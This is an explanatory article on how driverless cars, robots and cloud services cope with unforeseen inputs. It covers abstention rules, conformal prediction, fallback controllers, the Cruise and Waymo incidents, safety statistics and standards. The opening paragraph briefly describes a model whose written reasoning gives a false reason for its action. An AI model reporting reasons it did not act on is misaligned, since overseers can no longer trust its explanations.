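Even perfect agreement would not prove that the stated reason was the real one, because the check compares only the manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left. A model could write that it was slowing for roadworks when it was responding to the brake lights ahead. It would pass the check until it came to roadworks on an empty road, where there would be no brake lights to respond to. Researchers could test this by removing the roadworks from the scene and checking whether the car still slowed.

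Reasoning seems more useful when it matches what the camera shows. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on three sets of unfamiliar videos. Models whose reasoning steps better matched the video kept more of their accuracy (correlation 0.83), even when their ordinary accuracy was almost equal. But eight models are a small sample, and a correlation can't show that better-grounded reasoning caused the difference.

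### Adapting during use

A model can also keep adjusting after training through test-time adaptation, which uses incoming inputs to update some of the model's internal numbers without needing the correct answers. For example, when fog makes images paler, the model might recalculate the averages it uses to normalise them. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) addresses this kind of adaptation in models that link images and text.

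Adapting a model while it is in use suits gradual covariate shift, in which many similar inputs arrive in a row. It is much less suited to a single strange event, which may be over before the model has adapted. Some methods also train the model to be more confident in its own predictions. If a car has labelled a Onewheel rider a pedestrian, such an update could increase the model's confidence in the wrong label.

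## What should a system do when it is unsure?

However widely developers train a system, it will still meet inputs that it can't handle with confidence. It can then abstain, which means declining to answer or act, and either ask a person for help or switch to a fallback, a simpler and safer behaviour. Abstaining can also cause harm, for example when a car stops and blocks an ambulance.

### When to abstain

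C. K. Chow published the standard rule in papers on character recognition in 1957 and 1970. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the system's most likely answer has probability p, giving that answer costs 1 − p on average. The system should therefore abstain when

p < 1 − c

For example, a car's software might give a 90% probability that someone at a junction is an ordinary pedestrian and a 10% probability that it is an officer directing traffic. If mistaking an officer for a pedestrian counts as a loss of 1, treating the person as a pedestrian has an expected loss of 0.1. The car should carry on if slowing down to check has a loss of 0.2, but it should check if that loss is only 0.05.

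The probability has to be accurate only near the threshold. If the cost of abstaining is c = 0.2, it is enough to know that p is above 0.8, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. Whether p is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a general version of the rule in which the cost of abstaining can differ from one input to the next. For example, stopping is much more dangerous on a railway crossing than on an empty side street. If c is 1 or more, abstaining is at least as bad as a mistake, so the system should always go with its best guess.

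Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. The probabilities are likely to be least accurate on unfamiliar inputs. The two-class model that assigned a probability of almost 1 to a motorcycle being a cyclist would not abstain at any realistic value of c. The system can also use a detector score to decide when to abstain, but detectors miss many unfamiliar inputs too.

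### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to get a guaranteed error rate from a model whose confidence is unreliable. The model gives a list of plausible answers instead of one, and engineers use labelled examples kept out of training to work out how long the list has to be.

Suppose they have 19 such examples and want the list to contain the right answer at least 80% of the time. They give each example a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer, and sort the scores. They then take the 16th lowest, because (19 + 1) × 0.8 = 16. If that score is 0.7, the list for a new input will contain every answer the model gives a confidence of at least 0.3.

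The reasoning is the same as for a robot monitor whose threshold comes from 19 successful runs. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so 80% of the time it is among the lowest 16 and the right answer is on the list. With N examples and a permitted error rate of ε, engineers take the score in place (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and the guarantee is

P(the right answer is on the list) ≥ 1 − ε

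The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the lists will be longer. But it holds only on average over all inputs. If 1% of requests are strange and the list is wrong for every one of them, the system can still meet its 80% target by being right on 80.8% of the rest.

The argument also needs the old and new examples to be exchangeable. Informally, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, this means a sequence of examples is equally likely to appear in any order. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) describes ways this can fail, including gradual drift and correlation between inputs that are close together in time or space. As with the robot monitor, a move to an unfamiliar home can also break the guarantee, and the list of possible answers may then omit the right one more often than the engineers intended.

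*Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) explains, in a summary of this research, that the guarantee weakens as the distance between the old and new distributions grows. This distance is usually measured by the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. If the new inputs are independent of the calibration examples, the guarantee falls from 1 − ε to 1 − ε − d at worst. With a target of 80% and a distance of 0.3, the right answer is on the list at least 50% of the time. With the same target, there is no guarantee at a distance of 0.8 or more. A novel class has no overlap with the calibration examples, so its distance from them is 1.

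Giving recent examples more weight can help when conditions drift slowly but, like test-time adaptation, does little for a single strange event.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a question. The system, KnowNo, receives instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model proposes four next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence score, and conformal prediction keeps the plausible ones.

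If the threshold is 0.3 and the model's confidence is 0.48 for the plastic bowl and 0.41 for the metal one, both stay on the list, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If its confidence is 0.85 for the plastic bowl, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead.

The method has to change for a chore with several steps. Each action affects what the robot's cameras show next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole chore as one example and score it by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step.

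The researchers tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler rule that adds options to the list, most likely first, until the total confidence in them passes a threshold. The table gives percentages.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
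| Sorting food (target 75) | KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| | Simpler rule | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| | No help | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Office kitchen (target 85) | KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| | Simpler rule | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| | No help | 62 | 51 | 0 |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan and asked for help less often than the simpler rule, but it still asked in most trials, partly because the researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. The food-sorting robot knew only some of the person's tastes, so it would have needed to ask some questions however intelligent it was. When Ren and colleagues ran the kitchen task without the physical robot and with GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, the system still met the target but asked for help in 86% of cases.

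In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The guarantee covers only the plan, and it assumes that the text given to the language model describes all the relevant objects and that the person answers correctly. If the cameras missed an object, the robot could therefore be confident in a wrong plan.

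Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration examples in the owner's home. This would deal with the unfamiliar kitchen, at least until the household changed. However, labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

A robot can also know what its owner wants but be unable to do it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends the method to such cases. The robot generates several possible movements, and a world model predicts the result of each. A model then describes these results in words, and conformal prediction keeps the descriptions that plausibly match the instruction, including "none of the above" if that is plausible. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks what the owner meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the owner to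 show it the right movement and learns from the correction.

Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that trusted the model's confidence. Separating requests for an answer from requests to guide the robot's arm is useful because answering a question takes seconds, while guiding an arm takes skill and time. 1X plans to have remote operators guide its NEO robot through chores it hasn't learned. But Yuan and colleagues' method depends on the world model, which may be wrong about an unfamiliar cupboard.

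### Backup controllers, safe stops and rollback

A person can't always answer in time, so many systems also need a fallback that works without human help. In a design called Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller does the normal work and a simple one stands by. Engineers can't prove much about the complex controller, but they can prove that the simple one will keep the system safe if a monitor switches to it early enough.

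For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the simple backup controller might just brake at 6 metres per second squared. The car then needs 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the road ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the backup has to take over while at least 35.3 metres of clear road remain. Until then, a learned controller can drive without restriction.

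The proof applies only when its assumptions hold. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need 200 metres to stop. The monitor also needs an estimate of how much clear road is ahead, which often comes from the same learned perception whose errors the backup is supposed to guard against.

The driverless car industry calls the end state of a fallback a "minimal risk condition". This usually means that the car has stopped, preferably at the side of the road. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the industry standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith wants the standard to set a minimum level of safety, so that a car couldn't meet it just by pausing in a lane of moving traffic.

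Unlike cars, cloud services can undo a change. Engineers usually release a new version to a small share of their machines, watch for errors, and expand the release in stages. If errors rise, they roll back to the previous version. A rollback is fast because nobody has to understand the fault first. Cloudflare ended most of its outage by sending out an older feature file.

Staged release catches common faults much better than rare ones. If the first stage handles 10,000 requests and one request in 1,000 triggers a fault, engineers are almost certain to see it. If only one request in a million triggers it, the chance that it will appear at that stage is about 1%. And if a new kind of customer request triggers a fault that has been in the software for years, returning to the previous version won't help, because that version has the same fault.

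Engineers also have to choose a default for when a model gives no answer. Suppose a shop's fraud detector fails, one payment in 500 is fraudulent, and refusing a payment costs the shop $5 in lost business. Approving a payment costs 0.2% of its value on average, so the shop should approve payments below $2,500 and hold larger ones. This is Chow's rule again, with a cost that depends on the input. A default chosen without such a calculation can do harm, as when Cloudflare's older software gave every visitor a bot score of zero.

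### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used investigations that Cruise had commissioned to reconstruct what the car did.

The car had tracked the woman as she crossed its lane and stopped in the next one, but its software did not account for the possibility that the other car might hit her. After that collision, it tracked her only intermittently. It still detected something in the road ahead, and began to brake a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 miles per hour. According to the investigators, the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, about half a second earlier.

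The front wheel ran over her and the car stopped with her underneath. Its software had classified the accident as a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one, so the car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, although one of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. She survived with severe injuries.

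The car dragged the woman because it pulled over as a fallback based on a wrong diagnosis. Stopping requires little information about the surroundings, but pulling over requires more driving, and the car did this just after an event that had confused its perception. Another fallback, which did not depend on identifying a person, limited the damage. The woman's body was resisting the car's movement, which made one wheel spin, and the software stopped the car when it detected the slip. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

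Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the collision, when the car was already pulling over. They could see and hear what had happened. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise concludes that waiting for confirmation could have prevented the dragging. Koopman suggests that one reason the designers might have chosen otherwise is that critics had attacked Cruise for cars that stopped and blocked traffic.

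Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the company said an updated car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. The change corrects this error but leaves more cars in the road after minor collisions. Cruise later closed its robotaxi business.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

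In a more detailed account to California's regulators, Waymo (2026) said that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The 829 Waymo cars driving in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company had at first refused to give the number, calling it a trade secret.

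During the blackout, at least three Waymo cars also directly hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and one person spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests that overloaded the help for its cars.

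### How many helpers does a fleet need?

The number of helpers a fleet keeps busy is the number of cars times the requests per car per hour times the hours each request takes. If 1,000 cars each ask for help 0.1 times an hour and a request takes two minutes, the requests take 200 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy about three people. If a blackout raises the rate to 3 requests per car per hour, they take 6,000 minutes, enough to occupy 100 people. The company would need some more people because requests arrive unevenly.

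Suppose this company has 70 helpers, who can answer a total of 2,100 requests an hour. The backlog eventually levels off because a waiting car sends no new requests. At that point, 700 cars are still driving and generating 2,100 requests an hour, and the other 300 are standing still. If the jams then cause the moving cars to send requests twice as often, only 350 can keep moving and 650 stand still, even though each car may be behaving sensibly.

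In February 2026, two months after the blackout, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars worldwide, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). We can't tell from the blackout how busy these staff normally are, because Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars request help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose this.

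More staff would shorten the queue, but Smith points out that how a company manages it also matters. Some Waymos were blocking others during the blackout, so answering requests in the order they arrived could have left a car at the front of a jam waiting while those behind it received permission to go. According to City AM's *Waymo's Black Mirror moment raises questions for London launch*, Waymo said that the outage had also delayed some replies by affecting local connectivity. If all the wireless networks had failed, helpers could not have reached the cars, however many were on duty.

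Helpers also make mistakes. The companies told the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote helper gave it incorrect information. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people answer correctly, so it would not cover such a case.

### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's changes

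Koopman told Fortune that Waymo's trouble during the blackout appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software, because the company could not handle so many requests at once. Koopman thinks Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo told the city that it had waited in order to get passengers to their destinations. That is a reasonable aim, but Waymo's own timeline shows that the service ran for nearly an hour after requests surged.

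Waymo described the event as a novel challenge, while Koopman called it "entirely foreseeable" in a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2025). Both descriptions are partly right. Waymo had foreseen dark signals, and its cars could cross them, but it had not prepared for thousands of them on the same evening. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations. Both say large fleets should need additional permits.

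Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, so its staff can react sooner. It can also tell its cars that a region has a blackout. A Waymo manager said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

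Chow's rule helps explain why this makes sense. Suppose a car estimates a 99% chance that it can cross safely. If an unsafe crossing counts as a loss of 1, going ahead has an expected loss of 0.01. On a normal day, the loss from asking might be only 0.001, so the car should ask. In a blackout, the wait is long and the car blocks a junction, so the loss from asking might be 0.02, and the car should go. The loss from asking depends on how many other cars are asking, and a single car can't get that number unless the company sends it.

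Crossing without human confirmation is still risky. If the cars misjudged 1% of 7,000 crossings, they would make 70 unsafe moves. Data about the power outage should make the cars less likely to misread a dark signal, but Waymo has not published error rates for crossings with and without human confirmation.

These changes are also specific to power cuts. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars again blocked streets in San Francisco when more than 100,000 people came for the fireworks. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes a letter in which the mayor cited reports that the manual overrides meant for public safety staff had not worked as designed. Later that month, a congressman proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). In November, Waymo paused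 its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

Some residents want the cars off the streets during big events. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that this could work for a while in some situations but not permanently, because a hospital technician still has to get to the emergency room.

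## How can safety be shown against events nobody listed?

Waymo's new procedures for power cuts did not help its cars with the crowds at a fireworks display. Similarly, a system can pass a test for every event on a list and still fail when something unlisted happens. One alternative is for a company to run its system in the real world for long enough and count every accident, whatever its cause. The count will then include surprises roughly as often as they occur.

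### How many miles without a death?

Suppose that a failure has the same small chance p on every trial and that trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a robot does 300 chores without breaking anything, its owner can be 95% confident that it breaks something in at most about 1% of such chores.

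Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the same kind of calculation for driverless cars in a 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute. Human drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3 / (1.09 / 100 million)). A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

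Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counts two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, points out that this death rate is higher than that of American drivers, which is about one death per 80 million miles.

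Two events are far too few to support that comparison. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one fatal crash in about 18 million miles to one in about 520 million. The two rates also measure different things. The national rate counts each death once and divides the total by the miles driven by all vehicles, while Waymo's record includes every fatal crash in which something hit one of its cars. In January 2025, for example, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light when a Tesla doing 98 miles per hour hit the queue and killed someone in another car (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*).

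Raifman and Koopman both agree that the mileage is too low for a verdict. Koopman thinks a clear comparison of deaths will take about 2 billion miles, and Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, accepts that such a comparison can't be made yet.

### Software updates and new cities

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same, but each software update may change it. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and uses a release for eight weeks. Even if nobody dies in those 32 million miles, the data only show that the death rate is below about 9.4 per 100 million miles, a limit more than eight times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

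Resetting the safety record after every update seems too strict, because most of the software and all of the hardware usually carry over, and Waymo tests each major release before using it. But a change to one part of the software caused the school-bus fault of 2025, so the size of an update is a poor guide to how much of the old record still applies. Waymo combines all its releases in its published comparison because dividing up the miles would weaken the statistics. The comparison therefore describes an average of past software rather than the version now on the road.

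A new city raises the same problem. Waymo's safety record seems to carry over between the cities for which it has published data. Its rate of crashes with any injury ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quotes, considers this consistency a strength of the evidence. None of these cities gets much snow, though, so their data help little in predicting how the cars would perform in a Boston winter. Waymo cautions against extrapolating its safety performance from one place to another.

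Insurers have to set a price before such questions have an answer. They often use credibility weighting:

estimated rate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × rate elsewhere

The weight Z given to local evidence grows from 0 towards 1 as that evidence accumulates. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies the method to driverless cars whose operating conditions change. Suppose a fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles elsewhere and 1.5 in its first months in a new city. With Z at 0.25, the estimate is 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 0.67, or about 0.88. The estimate depends heavily on Z, and somebody has to judge how much the new city resembles the old ones.

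### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo has driven enough miles to compare its injury rate with the human benchmark. The table covers its driverless miles up to June 2026. The crash counts are calculated from the published reductions, and the intervals from those counts, treating the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction, with 95% interval |
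|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79 to 85) |

Chance alone can't explain reductions this large, so the dispute is about whether the benchmark is fair. Waymo bases it on police-reported crashes and total mileage for ordinary passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It does not adjust for the time of day. For injuries, it assumes that 32% of human crashes are not reported to the police and raises the benchmark to match. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag benchmark has no such correction and also gives a reduction of 82%.

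The figures for single cities need more care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. By the rule of three, having none in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles puts the true rate below about 0.045 per million miles with 95% confidence, well below the human rate of 0.15. But Atlanta's 8.6 million miles only put the rate below about 0.35, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22 there. A fleet with the same crash rate as Atlanta's human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of no serious-injury crashes over that distance.

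The strongest independent support comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the 22% of crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

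The overall figure combines cities with very different results. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample was small.

IIHS still had to rely on mileage Waymo supplies voluntarily and on descriptions written by the companies. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify crashes from the same kind of federal report. In 512 reports, a separate field listed a police agency, but the model classified 240 of those crashes as too minor to report to the police. The written description didn't mention the police in 237 of the 240. Human readers could make the same mistake, which would make the cars look safer than they are.

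Jang also examined how empty cars affect injury rates. Among the more serious driverless crashes from several companies, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap with human drivers. Waymo replies that airbags go off in empty cars too, and that its airbag crashes are down by about as much as its injuries. This is a good argument that the cars crash less, but some of the reduction in injuries probably comes from empty seats.

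Researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans retracted an analysis of Waymo's safety because of discrepancies in New York City's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*. They had reported in July 2026 that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. The analysis was based on three Waymo crashes, including the collision at the red light.

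Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test centre, told Zipper he prefers designed experiments to figures that a company chooses to share. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports his group's experiments on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system showed 6 of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed dangerous situations that nobody had known about. These results do not apply to Waymo's software, but they suggest that outsiders can find some unlisted failures before the public encounters them.

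### A low overall rate and a dangerous gap

A fleet's overall injury rate is an average over all the situations it meets:

overall rate = Σ (share of miles in a situation × injury rate in that situation)

Suppose, using invented figures, that one mile in 10,000 passes a road crew behind cones, and that on these miles human drivers cause 10 injury crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet causes 500. The fleet is 50 times as dangerous there, but the situation adds only 0.05 to its overall rate (500 / 10,000). If Waymo's rate of 0.67 included such a gap, closing it would lower the rate to 0.62 and improve the reduction from 82% to 84%, which hardly anyone would notice in the published figures. But over 271 million miles, the fleet would cause about 14 injury crashes near road crews, where human drivers would have caused about 0.3.

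The good average would still matter, because the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars avoided would have hurt people too. But those people are mostly not the road crews, who gain little from safer junctions across town. Weighing the benefit against the harm also makes little sense when a company can fix or avoid the dangerous situation and keep the benefit everywhere else. California's freeway ban in November 2026 did roughly this by letting Waymo keep operating on ordinary streets.

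In that case the average couldn't have shown the gap, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. It also counts only crashes, so it doesn't include events where a car drives into a closed lane without hitting anyone.

### What the standards ask for

Safety standards instead cover how a company looked for dangers before its cars drove those miles. The older standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with parts that break, while ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with systems that do harm while working as designed, for example because a camera misreads a scene.

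ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. For known hazards, engineers can change the design, restrict where the vehicle drives, and test again. To find unknown ones, they use long road trials, randomised simulation and monitoring of cars in service. Waymo's school-bus fault was an unknown hazard until monitoring revealed it in September 2025. Nobody can measure the unknown area directly, so developers estimate it from how long they have searched without finding anything new, which again relies on the rule of three and its assumptions.

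UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 that Koopman helped write, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument in which each claim rests on narrower claims and finally on evidence. For example, a company might claim that its car never passes a school bus with its stop arm out. It could support this with claims that the car detects stop arms, stays stopped until they retract, and has no rule that overrides staying stopped. The last claim would have been false in Waymo's case, and a reviewer might have asked for evidence of it. UL 4600 also has companies monitor indicators that would show a claim to be wrong, so a single illegal pass should lead engineers to re-examine the argument. The standard doesn't set an acceptable crash rate, and a well-organised argument can omit something that none of its writers or reviewers thought of.

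ISO/PAS 8800, published at the end of 2024, extends this work to AI components in road vehicles. It covers topics that older standards barely address, such as whether the training data represents the conditions of use, how a model behaves outside those conditions, and what developers must recheck after retraining. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard because it needs less agreement.

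The main standard for home robots is ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. It dates from 2014, and ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more widely. Makers have to assess hazards from a robot's movement, shape and power supply, and from wrong decisions it makes on its own. They can reduce these risks by limiting speed and force or by adding a protective stop, which work even if the robot has misidentified an object. But a two-legged robot may fall over if it loses power, so ISO has started separate work on machines that have to balance.

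### Breaking a service on purpose

Cloud engineers can test a live system by deliberately causing failures in it, which would be reckless with a car in traffic. Netflix made the practice well known around 2011 with Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. Engineers usually start by choosing a measure of normal service, such as successful requests per second, and predicting that it will hold steady. They then inject a fault into a small part of the system, compare that part with the rest, and stop the experiment if customers start to suffer.

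The advantage is that engineers don't have to foresee why something will fail. A server may go offline because of a fire, a bad update or a cut cable, and the service needs much the same response to all three. Engineers could have prepared for Cloudflare's 2025 outage by sending an oversized feature file to a few test machines, without guessing that a change in database permissions would produce one.

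They still have to think of feeding in a bad file, though. Fuzzing, a related technique, reduces the need for imagination by generating huge numbers of random or damaged inputs. In 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported that random characters had crashed or hung more than a quarter of the standard Unix programs they tried.

The rule of three applies here too. If a program processes 3,000 randomly generated files without failing, its failure rate on files from the same generator is probably below 0.1%. But if the generator never makes a file with more than 200 features, the test provides no evidence about files with 201.

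### Proving that a network behaves

Formal verification uses proof instead of testing a sample of inputs. Engineers specify a set of inputs X and a condition on the output, and a program tries to prove that the network f meets the condition for every x in X, including inputs nobody has tested.

A tiny network shows how this can work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
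h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

Suppose the car brakes if the score 2h₂ − 3h₁ is positive. Engineers want to know whether it will brake whenever x₁ is within 0.1 of 1 and x₂ is within 0.1 of 0.5. Across that range, h₁ stays between 0.3 and 0.7 and h₂ between 1.3 and 1.7. The score is therefore at least 2 × 1.3 − 3 × 0.7 = 0.5, so the car brakes for every input in the range.

If the inputs may vary by 0.2, the same method gives a lower bound of −0.5, which doesn't prove that the car will always brake. It would, because the true minimum is 0.3. The bound is too low because the method combines the lowest h₂ with the highest h₁, which no single input produces. More exact methods avoid this problem, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of units. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used an exact method called Reluplex to prove properties of experimental networks for preventing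 aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units and took five numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Networks that process camera images have far more hidden units and inputs.

The main limit of a proof is that somebody has to specify the set of inputs it covers, and faster computers and better algorithms won't change that. Engineers can specify "every image that differs from this photograph by at most 1% in each pixel", and a proof then covers more images than anyone could test. But none of those images shows a Onewheel unless the original did. Nobody knows how to define "every image of something a car should avoid" in terms of pixels, and such a definition would make the network largely unnecessary. An unforeseen input lies outside the specification, so the proof doesn't cover it.

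Proofs are more useful for parts of a system that don't have to recognise anything, such as the simple braking controller in a Simplex design.

### What the law requires

American federal law doesn't require a company to prove that a driverless car is safe before selling or operating it. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the standards for brakes, lights and so on, and NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. Since 2021 it has also required reports of crashes involving automated driving. Under the rules as changed in June 2025, companies must still report any crash with an injury, but a crash that only damages property now counts if the damage exceeds $1,000, if a single vehicle was involved, or if the automated car hit something (Waymo, 2025). Companies don't have to report their mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. The reporting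 requirement also covers only crashes, so a car that enters a flooded road or a closed lane and comes out undamaged may never appear in the data.

States add their own rules. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can send a company an electronic message marking an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. This is useful for unforeseen events because the cars don't have to recognise the emergency, but it depends on an official sending the message and on a working connection.

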